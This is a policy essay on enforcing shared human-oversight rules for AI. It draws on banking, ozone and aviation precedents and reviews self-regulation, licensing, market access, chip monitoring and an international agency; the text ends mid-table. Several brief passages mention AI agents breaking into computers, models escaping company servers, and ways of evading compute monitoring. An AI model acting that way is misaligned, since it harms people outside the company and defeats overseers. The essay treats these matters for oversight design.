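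After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee agreed on a stricter set of rules, Basel III, and began to grade how closely members' own rules matched it. The grades are "compliant", "largely compliant", "materially non-compliant" and "non-compliant". Teams from other countries' authorities review the text of a member's rules. They do not judge whether a particular bank has enough capital or whether its supervisor is effective.

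In 2012 a preliminary report found that the EU's draft bank capital rules fell materially short in two respects. Fox Business' *Basel slams EU implementation of bank capital rules* explained that European banks could hold too little capital against risky assets, or capital too weak to absorb losses, and so gain an unfair advantage.

In its full assessment of the EU in December 2014, the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* rated eight of the 14 components compliant and four largely compliant. It rated one, on banks' own models of credit risk, materially non-compliant. It rated the last non-compliant because the EU exempted some derivatives from a capital charge, as Regulation Tomorrow reported. The overall grade was "materially non-compliant", the lowest the committee had given any member, according to Bloomberg's *Basel Faults EU for Deviations From International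 Bank Standards*.

The United States received an overall grade of "largely compliant" on the same day, though two of its components were materially non-compliant. China, Brazil, Switzerland and several others had received the top grade. But 14 of the world's 30 most important banking groups were headquartered in the EU, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why Europe should comply with new banking rules* (2014), so the EU's grade, the worst of these, applied to nearly half of them.

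One disputed rule concerned loans to small businesses. If a bank lends €100 million to such firms and the loans carry a standard risk weight, the 8 percent minimum requires €8 million of capital. EU law multiplies that by 0.7619, reducing it to about €6.1 million. European politicians had a legitimate aim of protecting lending to small firms, which depend heavily on banks, but the lower requirement does not make the loans safer.

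The bad grade had some effect. In its *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union*, the Basel Committee welcomed the EU's commitment to move closer to the standards, including limits on favourable treatment for government debt. But the EU law that has applied since January 2025 keeps both the discount for small businesses and the derivatives exemption, and nobody could fine the EU or shut its banks out of other markets for keeping them.

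The Basel Committee finished the last part of Basel III in 2017, and after a pandemic delay its members were supposed to apply it from January 2023. The EU applied most of it two years late. It also postponed the rules on trading risk, first to January 2026 and then to January 2027, so that its banks would not face them before their American rivals did. Britain chose January 2027 for most of its version.

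In July 2023, American regulators proposed rules that would have raised capital requirements for large banks by about 16 percent. Banks campaigned hard against the plan, and in September 2024 the Federal Reserve announced a much softer one. At the end of 2025 the United States still had no final rule, and its regulators were preparing another proposal. Each delay gave regulators in other jurisdictions a reason to delay their own rules.

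Large banks still hold far more capital than they did before the 2008 financial crisis. But national laws and supervisors enforce those capital requirements, so the increase is weak evidence that grades alone are effective.

### The ozone treaty's trade ban and its fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. A country that stayed out could have made CFCs for everyone else, so the treaty required members to stop importing them from non-members, and later to stop exporting to them. Members also restricted imports of products that contained CFCs. Non-members could still trade if they showed that they were following the treaty's rules.

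The penalty for staying out grew as more countries joined, because outsiders lost another market with each new member. Poorer countries also had a reason to join. They got ten more years to phase out the main chemicals and, from 1991, money to do it. Richer members have since paid more than $4 billion into the treaty's Multilateral Fund, which covers the extra cost of changing factories and equipment. By 2009 every UN member had joined.

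The effects of the ban, the fund and technology are difficult to separate. Chemical companies developed substitutes fairly quickly, which made the treaty much cheaper to obey than a limit on fossil fuels would be.

The Montreal Protocol's members have combined pressure with help when a country fell behind. In 1995 Russia said it could not stop making CFCs by the 1996 deadline. The other members restricted its exports, donors paid to close its factories, and production ended in 2000.

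### The missing CFC-11

Countries reported almost no production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, after 2006. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and his colleagues reported that its concentration in the air had fallen only half as fast since 2012 as it had before. They calculated that annual global emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000. An increase that large and sudden pointed to new production, not just leaks from old refrigerators and buildings.

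Two months later the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese foam companies had admitted using the gas. Its investigators were told that CFC-11 was cheaper and worked better than the alternatives.

In 2019 Matthew Rigby and his colleagues traced much of the increase by combining air samples from stations in South Korea and Japan with models of the wind. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with most of the increase coming from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. That explained at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise, and no station was in the right place to locate the source of the rest.

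China inspected foam and chemical companies, destroyed illegal stocks and prosecuted offenders. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to roughly 52,000 tonnes, close to their level before the rise. Emissions from eastern China fell to about 5,000 tonnes, below their average for 2008–2012.

The timing makes enforcement the most plausible cause of the fall. The evidence is unusually good because scientists measured the pollution itself rather than the number of inspections. The treaty's members publicised the problem and asked for information, but they imposed no penalty on China. The Chinese government punished the companies.

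A station in another country could detect the violators' emissions, but outsiders have no equivalent way to check whether anyone is supervising an AI model inside a company.

### Four ways to correct a violator

| Regime | Who detects | Who punishes | What the violator loses | How long correction took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping | Port inspectors | The port's government | Days of income; after repeated detentions, access to the region's ports | 5.6 days for the average detained ship; weak flags can stay on the Black List for years |
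| Aviation | ICAO, US and EU officials | The United States and the EU | New routes, or all access | 28 months for Mexico's US rating; more than nine years for Thailand's; 11 years for the last Indonesian airlines on the EU list |
| Banking | Officials from other countries' authorities | Nobody | Reputation | Some EU rules criticised in 2012 and 2014 are still in force |
| Ozone | Scientists who sample the air, and campaigners | The violator's own government; members can also restrict trade | Fines or prison for companies and their managers; trade or aid for states | About six years to detect the CFC-11 rise, then roughly one year to reverse it |

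The times are only roughly comparable, since replacing a fire door is much easier than rebuilding a national aviation authority, but the difference between banking and the other three is probably not due to chance. A shipowner loses money when a flag gets a bad reputation, and an airline loses routes when its government neglects supervision, so both have reason to press for improvement or go elsewhere. European banks benefited from the rules for which the EU received its bad grade, so they had strong reason to defend them.

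## Are many different rules worse than one?

Several rules can be better than one if they overlap, because a model that one rule doesn't cover may still be covered by another. They are worse if they make companies repeat the same work for several governments or leave a dangerous activity uncovered. The best international evidence shows that the problems are mostly missing and unenforceable rules, so filling the gaps is more urgent than merging existing rules.

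### Harmless, costly and dangerous differences

Some differences between rules hardly matter. California's law requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework", while the EU's code of practice asks for a "safety and security framework". OpenAI addresses both in one document, so the different names create very little extra work for it.

Other differences waste money. Suppose Britain and the EU both want to know whether a new model could help a beginner make a pathogen, and their evaluators each ask it the same 500 questions. The developer has to arrange secure access twice, and the second test reveals almost nothing new. A different second test would be more useful. If two teams each have an independent 60 percent chance of finding a flaw, at least one will find it 84 percent of the time (1 − 0.4²). If the second team only repeats the first team's questions, the chance stays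 close to 60 percent.

Differences between countries' rules become dangerous when no rule covers a hazardous activity. For example, a developer that sells nothing abroad might work in a country with no AI law. It could let an AI agent write the training code for its next model and turn off the monitoring software because monitoring slows the work down. No law would require anyone to watch the agent, but if the agent broke into computers in other countries, those countries would suffer the damage.

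Merging rules can also create a gap. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk but below California's. If both governments adopted California's threshold, their rules would be consistent, but the shared rule would not cover that model.

### The case for one authority

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares centralised and fragmented governance using the history of trade, environmental and other agreements. It treats centralisation as a matter of degree. For example, the WTO oversees most trade rules, whereas hundreds of separate agreements cover the environment.

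A single authority could save money. Companies could report each incident once and prepare for one set of tests, and regulators would not have to compete for the same few experts. Poorer countries and charities, which often cannot afford to send people to every meeting, could also take part more easily. But these savings depend on the new authority replacing existing ones. If California, the EU and the White House task force all kept their own reporting systems, a global system would just give companies another report to file.

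A single set of rules could also prevent rules from working against each other. The Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Governments did not agree to cut hydrofluorocarbons until 2016, long after they had begun negotiating climate treaties. AI rules could conflict similarly if a privacy regulator told a company to delete logs that a safety regulator wanted it to keep.

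Finally, a single authority would give companies and governments fewer places to look for a weaker rule. Cihon and colleagues describe how rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from one UN body to another and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. A single authority would help only if every important country joined and the common rule was strict, because a weak global rule would end regulatory arbitrage by making every country equally lax.

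It is hard for an international agreement to have both wide membership and strict rules. Negotiators put few legal obligations in the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, partly so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the country later withdrew anyway.

### The case for several

Large agreements are also slow to negotiate. Cihon and colleagues report that 19 countries took eight months in 1947 to agree on a 26 percent cut in tariffs. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38 percent cut. An AI treaty that took that long would probably regulate models no longer in use.

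In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, Keohane and Victor (2010) argue that a loose set of institutions can be more flexible than any single one that governments could realistically create. Their argument rests on three premises: countries want different things, climate change is several different problems, and nobody knows in advance which policies governments can carry out. They concede that a legitimate, adaptable and effective single regime would probably be better, but they object to comparing real institutions with an ideal one that no government can bring about.

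All three premises seem to hold for AI. The United States and China want different things, checking a clerk's decisions takes different skills from securing a training run, and there is still no agreed test of effective oversight.

Keohane and Victor also warn that a single institution can become a monopoly that is hard to correct. Under the Kyoto Protocol, rich countries could earn credits by paying for emission cuts in poorer ones. Studies suggested that perhaps two-thirds or more of the credits did not represent real cuts, but the UN process made the scheme very difficult to fix. Keohane and Victor wanted several competing schemes, with buyers liable for the quality of the credits they bought.

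Liability is essential because competition between rules improves them only if whoever chooses between them suffers from a bad choice. A developer choosing where to locate may prefer the most lenient regulator, but a hospital that would have to pay for a model's mistakes has more reason to prefer a model that passed a strict test.

Different rules also let governments try different approaches and copy the ones that work. But governments need comparable results to tell which ones work, and few AI regulators publish them. Trial and error is also a poor way to deal with an irreversible disaster.

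A single mistaken rule does less damage if it applies in only one place, provided that other governments have not copied it. The same is partly true of a rule that an industry has shaped for its own benefit. Cihon and colleagues note that companies can lobby one global body more cheaply than many separate ones. But they add that powerful companies and states can afford to send representatives to every forum, while smaller groups cannot, so having many separate bodies gives only partial protection against industry influence.

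Countries may also reasonably disagree about risk. One country might let software reject college applicants without human review because it has too few admissions officers, while another might find that unacceptable. Such disagreement justifies different rules only if the people who could be harmed live in the country that accepted the risk and have some say in its laws. This is usually true for oversight of decisions but much less so for oversight of development, because a model that escapes from a company's servers can cause harm anywhere. The case for a common minimum is therefore much stronger for frontier developers than for colleges.

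Keohane and Victor propose six criteria for judging whether a collection of rules is good enough. They found that the Kyoto-era climate arrangements did not score well on any of them. Today's AI oversight rules do only slightly better.

| Criterion | What it requires | AI oversight rules in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | The parts fit together and support each other | Mixed: one document can address California's law and the EU's code, but the two define incidents differently |
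| Accountability | Someone can judge and penalise those who break the rules | Strong in a few statutes, absent from most shared commitments |
| Effectiveness | The rules are suitable and most parties comply | Doubtful: many developers published safety frameworks, but several weakened their promises to pause |
| Determinacy | The content is clear | Weak: the EU's Article 14 sets no measure of success |
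| Sustainability | Only a large shock would change the rules | Weak: the EU has postponed its main oversight duties, and the White House is challenging state laws |
| Epistemic quality | The rules fit the science, and their managers can revise them and answer for them | Mixed: companies revise their rules often, but limits on computing power go out of date quickly |

### A network like the internet's

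In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Komaitis (2026) supports mandatory testing and independent evaluation but is wary of the new institution that the Finnish-Norwegian call proposed. He prefers the internet's model, in which separate bodies write technical standards, allocate addresses and coordinate domain names, and none of them runs the whole network.

His best example is internet security. In 1988 a self-spreading program called the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet, and the initial response was uncoordinated. The United States set up a coordination centre, but it never became a global authority. Other networks and countries formed their own response teams, and from 1990 a forum called FIRST let the teams share what they learned.

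Komaitis wants government testing institutes to work together in a similar way. A researcher in Nairobi may notice a problem in a local language that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss. The finding would be more useful if an institute in London could reproduce it, so he calls for common testing standards, accreditation, secure ways to share sensitive information and controlled access to models. Countries would then spend less on duplicate tests and could still look for different problems.

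The comparison with the internet is weaker for compliance, because internet protocols are connection standards that networks have their own reasons to follow. A developer that refuses to let the Nairobi institute test its model may lose nothing, unless Kenya or a larger market can keep the product out. Komaitis acknowledges that AI is far more concentrated than the internet, and that a few companies control much of the computing power and expertise. His network could share evidence well, but governments would still have to make developers provide it.

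### Would common rules protect the largest companies?

David Sacks, the Trump adviser, thinks the leading developers want rules that would hold back their competitors. According to Axios, he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. He had already criticised a bill that would treat models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier models, and that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he predicted that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He conceded that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies.

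A rough calculation supports his worry about the threshold. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁵ operations would take about 6.9 million chip-hours and cost roughly $14 million. That cost excludes staff, data and failed experiments, but a well-funded start-up could afford the run, and the price will probably fall.

Other critics fear that a slowdown agreed among the largest companies would entrench the leaders just as others were trying to catch up (Allyn, 2026, *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*). The way governments write rules can have the same effect. In September, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that large companies had seen the White House's unpublished framework for reviewing frontier models, while open-source developers had largely been left out.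 Companies that have seen the framework can prepare for the review, while others may have to delay their products.

The big American developers also have a commercial reason to favour regulation. Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that they are warning about AI's dangers just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models are eroding their advantage. That is a good reason to examine their proposals closely, but it does not make the warnings false, since the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did happen.

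The largest AI companies disagree about common rules, which may suggest that such rules would not simply benefit them. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic, and Meta opposes any review before release.

Having many rules can hurt small companies even more than having one. Suppose complying with an oversight rule costs any company $2 million a year. This would be 0.01 percent of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion, but 20 percent for a start-up that earns $10 million. If five governments each imposed a different rule at the same cost, the large developer would spend 0.05 percent of its revenue and the start-up would spend all of it.

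Lawmakers can reduce the burden by exempting small companies, as California does for its heaviest duties. But a small company could still train a dangerous model. A light duty for every developer above the computing threshold, such as reporting serious incidents, would leave a smaller gap than a complete exemption.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks prefers product liability to government approval, and that Europe's strict liability rules start on 9 December 2026. Liability applies to companies of any size and does not require a regulator to predict every danger. But it usually works only after someone has suffered harm and can trace it to a product. Until something goes wrong, it would do little about a model that a developer supervises badly in-house.

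Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, accepts part of the charge but not Sacks's conclusion. He thinks AI needs regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI should not design it. This answers the danger of capture better than having no rule, because legislators can publish drafts, consult smaller developers and choose a threshold that none of the leading companies proposed.

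### What 135 countries have on paper

The broadest evidence on gaps comes from *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026). Researchers collected public evidence on 135 countries and jurisdictions from November 2023 to September 2025, and a separate team reviewed it. The index combines 37 indicators into a score from 0 to 100. Government policy makes up 60 percent of the score, background conditions such as the rule of law 30 percent, and civil society activity 10 percent. A country loses up to a tenth of its score if its government has used AI in ways that pose unacceptable risks, such as mass biometric surveillance.

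The average score was about 35. Developed countries averaged 55 and developing countries 27.

One indicator in the index covers human oversight. The table converts the index's regional percentages into numbers of countries. A framework can be anything from a binding law to a voluntary guideline, and an initiative is a practical government step, such as a training programme or an oversight body.

| Region | Countries assessed | With a framework on human oversight | With a government initiative on it |
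|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 39 | 15 | 5 |
| Asia and Oceania | 30 | 13 | 9 |
| Caribbean | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Europe | 32 | 27 | 12 |
| Middle East | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Northern America | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| South and Central America | 14 | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 135 | 72 | 35 |

Nearly half the countries had no framework on human oversight. Seventy-two had one, but only 35 countries had an initiative, so at least 37 of the 72 showed no practical step to carry out their framework.

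Most new AI frameworks also lack legal force. About 76 percent of those adopted since the index's previous edition are non-binding, whether the total is 197 or 215 (the index gives both). The EU's AI Act accounts for 51 of the 76 cases in which a country gained a binding rule on one of the index's topics. The index counts the Act as a binding rule on human oversight, but Article 14, which covers human oversight, does not apply yet, so the index probably overstates Europeans' current protection.

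Most of these differences are dangerous because they leave people without a rule or a way to enforce it. Some may reflect a deliberate choice to accept more risk, but Adams and colleagues point out that many governments are trying to attract investment and depend on foreign technology companies. If a country wants a strict rule but adopts a weak one because it fears losing access to AI services, it has not chosen freely.

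Adams and colleagues want common minimum protections, with room for each region to set its own priorities. They warn that if rich countries and technology companies write these protections, poorer countries will have to adopt standards they had little part in shaping and may be unable to enforce. Their concern resembles the incumbency objection, except that the incumbents are countries as well as companies.

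The index provides much less evidence about costly differences, because it does not measure what companies spend on duplicate tests. It also gives every country equal weight. A missing rule in Chad matters to people there whom an AI system might treat unfairly, but it has little effect on frontier development, which is concentrated in a few countries. The index does not assess companies either. The United States counts as having a framework on human oversight, even though its main federal policy binds only government agencies.

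## What could make a shared oversight rule enforceable?

A shared rule on human oversight needs someone who can detect breaches and someone who can penalize them. Governments, companies and researchers have proposed five main ways to do both: an industry self-regulator, national licensing, market-access conditions, checks on chips, and an international agency. Market-access conditions look the most promising for models that a company sells, because a few large economies could impose them without waiting for other countries. Enforcement is much harder for models that a company uses only in-house, because outsiders can't inspect them without the company's consent or its government's help.

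### An industry self-regulator

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that such a body was being developed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 but had not set out its enforcement powers. They do not appear to have launched it yet.

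Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a body under federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. The planned authority would support outside tests before release, write rules for reporting incidents and accredit auditors. Its planners had not decided whether it should also run tests, which a Commerce Department centre already does. 李 adds that Meta and many open-source developers would probably be outside the first round of evaluations, and that some people in the industry fear a new barrier to entry.

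The plan is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American brokerage firms. A firm that sells securities to the public generally has to join FINRA, which can fine, suspend or expel it. Expulsion usually puts the firm out of business. FINRA answers to a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

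Legal powers do not guarantee vigilance. Between 2003 and 2005 FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, received warnings from at least five sources that the financier Allen Stanford might be running a fraud, according to a review that FINRA's own board commissioned. The fraud, worth about $7 billion, continued until 2009. The Standards Authority would start with weaker legal powers, because no law would make a developer join and a member that disliked a finding could leave.

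American nuclear operators are a better example of companies policing one another. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island, because they feared that one more accident anywhere could close all their plants. Federal law also requires reactor operators across the country to contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. INPO's teams, which include staff from other plants, inspect each plant about every two years. Chief executives hear one another's grades at a private meeting, and a plant with a bad grade pays more for insurance.

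Even this did not always work without a regulator. Joseph Rees recounts in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators slept on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's top two executives left.

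A law could create a similar shared interest among AI developers, for instance by making each one pay up to $1 billion if any of them caused a disaster. Every developer would then have a strong financial reason to check that its rivals' shutdown systems worked. But nuclear utilities in the 1980s mostly had local monopolies, so they could show one another their mistakes without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and they already face an antitrust suit over their public support for slowing down.

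Commentators disagree about whether private control is a flaw. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) favors independent standard-setting and auditing over a regulator that the White House controls. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes the worry about White House control reasonable. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects to entrusting so much power to Amodei, whose company Karpf thinks is winning the race. *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (Wheeler, 2026) calls for decisions that serve the public interest. FINRA and INPO suggest a compromise, in which industry supplies the expertise and a public regulator can overrule it or close a company down. The Standards Authority, as planned, has the industry expertise but no public regulator with those powers.

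### National licensing and mandatory tests

A national regulator could forbid a developer to train or release a model until it passes a test. Most testing of frontier models now depends on agreements instead. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements". A month later, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, said that the gaps in British law included legal powers to obtain access to models, controls on internal use and a power to stop.

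The most detailed recent American proposal comes from Amodei's November essay. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises its five parts, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Developers would assess the risks whenever they started training a frontier model or using it in-house, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government or licensed private testers would examine models and could block both releases and internal training.
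- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's, as some bank supervisors do.
- A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- A model that crossed a capability threshold could not go further without matching gains in safety and security.

The waiting period is the newest idea and is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. Suppose a developer takes 120 days to build each model and immediately uses it to help build the next. It would produce about three generations a year. A 60-day wait would cut that to two, and a 90-day wait to about 1.7. These figures overstate the effect, because researchers could keep working with the older model in the meantime.

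Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days. During the 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable, although safety and security work can go ahead. In the example above, this wait would leave the developer with 2.7 generations a year. Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to at least January. According to Parekh, Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

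An evaluator with access to a company's usage records could check a waiting period fairly easily, and more easily than a duty of "effective" oversight. The definitions would be harder to enforce, because a developer could split one large advance into several small ones, none of them "significantly more capable" than the last. If the law copied Anthropic's exemption for safety work, a developer could describe ordinary research as safety research, since the same experiment often serves both purposes.

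Licensing also binds only companies under the regulator's jurisdiction. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Two 90-day waits a year could use up six months of that lead if Chinese developers did not wait too. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, concludes that a domestic slowdown is not enough, because making the risk very small would take many years and the American lead is much shorter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Nobody knows how long alignment research will take, so Lifland may be too pessimistic, but a national waiting period can provide only as much time as the American lead allows.

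The prospects for a bill in Congress have improved a little. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and their leaders have joined calls for a bill, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). President Trump, who has dismissed calls for regulation, could still veto it.

The companies also disagree about whether federal law should override state law. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would write the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then override the states (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. His version would be safer if the federal regulator were weak or a president stopped enforcing the law, but it would give companies more rules to follow.

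### Market access with mutual recognition

A government can apply its test to foreign developers by keeping untested models off its market, much as a port can detain an unsafe foreign ship. If several governments do this separately, a developer has to take much the same test several times. Mutual recognition avoids this repetition because each government accepts the results of testers that another has approved.

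The EU and the United States rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories. They first agreed to do so in 1998, but the arrangement stalled because American officials did not accept that all the European inspectorates were as good as their own. The two sides revised it in 2017, and by July 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration had assessed and recognised every EU country's inspectorate for human medicines. Each side still decides for itself which medicines to approve. AI regulators could likewise share evidence about a model without having to agree on whether it is safe enough to sell.

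One lenient tester can weaken oversight in every country that accepts its approvals. Until 2010, the French company PIP sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone. It could sell them across the EU because a German certification company, TÜV Rheinland, had approved its quality system. TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. An AI developer could similarly seek approval in the country with the most lenient testers. Governments could discourage this by giving every approved laboratory the same model with hidden flaws and withdrawing approval from laboratories that missed too many.

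Governments would also have to know what each other's tests cover. The White House has no plans to publish its framework for vetting frontier models, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Some secrecy is sensible, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to answer them. But the EU could hardly accept a pass on a test its officials had never read. Governments could share the questions confidentially and publish the subjects, pass marks and error rates. They are now mostly building separate systems, and CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* describes the result as "a cacophony rather than solutions".

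An AI agreement in which governments recognize one another's approvals should also let any of them withdraw a model quickly if new evidence appears, and then explain its reasons to the other members. China acted this quickly in March 2019, when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after a second crash, two days before the American regulator that had certified the aircraft did so.

Online services are harder to keep out than aircraft. In January 2025 Italy's privacy regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. People could still download the company's open-weight models and run them on their own computers. A ban works best against a company that wants paying business customers, because banks and hospitals rarely buy software their regulator has prohibited.

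Conditions on market access therefore cover released models, but they could cover in-house models too. A government could make a developer's right to sell depend partly on how the developer supervises those models, and have auditors check. A company that sold nothing abroad would have no reason to agree.

### Chips and large training runs

Inspectors could learn about a model before its release by monitoring the computers that train it. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of that size would take about 69 million chip-hours, or roughly 32,000 chips running for 90 days. Each chip might use 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, so the run would draw about 45 megawatts, as much as 37,000 American homes.

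An inspector would need to establish five things, and the later ones are much harder:

1. **How many chips exist.** Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, so governments could build a register from factory and sales records. They could start on this today.
2. **Where the large data centres are.** Satellite images, building permits and electricity connections already reveal most very large sites, though not what happens inside them.
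3. **Where each chip is.** A trusted server can send a chip a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is within 1,500 km. The method works in principle today, but engineers still have to secure it against owners who tamper with the chip.
4. **What a chip has been doing.** This still needs research. Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would hand over its training records, and an inspector would repeat small parts of the run to check that the fingerprints match. The inspector would have to do this without learning the company's secrets.
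5. **Whether the model in use is the one that passed the test.** An inspector can compare fingerprints of two files today. Proving that a company's servers are really running the approved file is harder, because the company controls the servers.

If the fourth step worked, inspectors would not have to examine many chips. In a country with a million registered chips, an illegal run on 32,000 of them would involve 3.2 percent. Inspectors who checked the saved records of 93 randomly chosen chips would have a 95 percent chance of finding the run, because the chance that n chips include none of the 32,000 is about 0.968ⁿ. For a run of 10²⁵ operations, which needs about 3,200 chips, they would have to check about 940 to have the same chance.

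Random checks would also help against distributed training, in which a developer spreads one run over several sites. If the larger run were split between twenty buildings, each would hold about 1,600 chips and draw just over two megawatts, too little to stand out on a satellite image. But the developer would still need the same number of chips in total, or somewhat more, so a random check of registered chips would be just as likely to find them. The company Prime Intellect showed in 2024 that distributed training works at a smaller scale, when it trained a model with 10 billion parameters on computers spread over three continents. That run used roughly 6 × 10²² operations, less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold, so it did not show that the method works at the frontier.

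Unregistered chips are a bigger weakness. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. That central figure would be enough for four runs of 10²⁶ operations at once. China also makes its own chips, so a complete register would need cooperation from China as well as from the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which control most of the rest of the supply chain.

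Limits on chips would not cover small training runs. As algorithms improve, a developer can match an older frontier model with far fewer operations. It can also improve a finished model with further training, or train a small model on a larger one's answers. Limits on chips could therefore delay the spread of a dangerous capability, perhaps by a few years, but not prevent it for good.

### An international agency

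In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders proposed an international authority, similar to the IAEA, that could require audits, inspect the most powerful AI systems and restrict how companies use them. The Finnish-Norwegian call of September 2026 asked UN members to explore a new institution but did not settle what powers it would have. Two more detailed plans propose quite different agencies.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes that the agency certify countries instead of companies. It would audit whether each government's own regulator was doing its job, much as ICAO does for aviation. Members would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries or to sell those countries specialised chips. Members would impose these penalties in their own markets, so the agency would need only modest powers and no permanent member of the Security Council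 could veto the penalties.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want a much stricter system. Their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The coalition would also monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Such a low limit would catch many distributed runs, but inspectors would have to watch universities and small companies as well as frontier developers.

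The second plan needs both the United States and China, and the first would be weak without them. Lifland thinks the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei rejects a pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

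A pause might persuade Chinese leaders that an offer was sincere. It could also tempt them to prolong the talks, because their developers would be catching up in the meantime. A short pause with a published end date would limit that temptation. For now, cooperation is much more modest. Amodei welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help prevent misunderstandings, but it gives neither side a way to check what the other reports.

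### One untested release

The table compares the five designs. The states in the last column are those without which the design would do little.

| Design | Who detects a breach | Who punishes it | What a developer could lose | States that must join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
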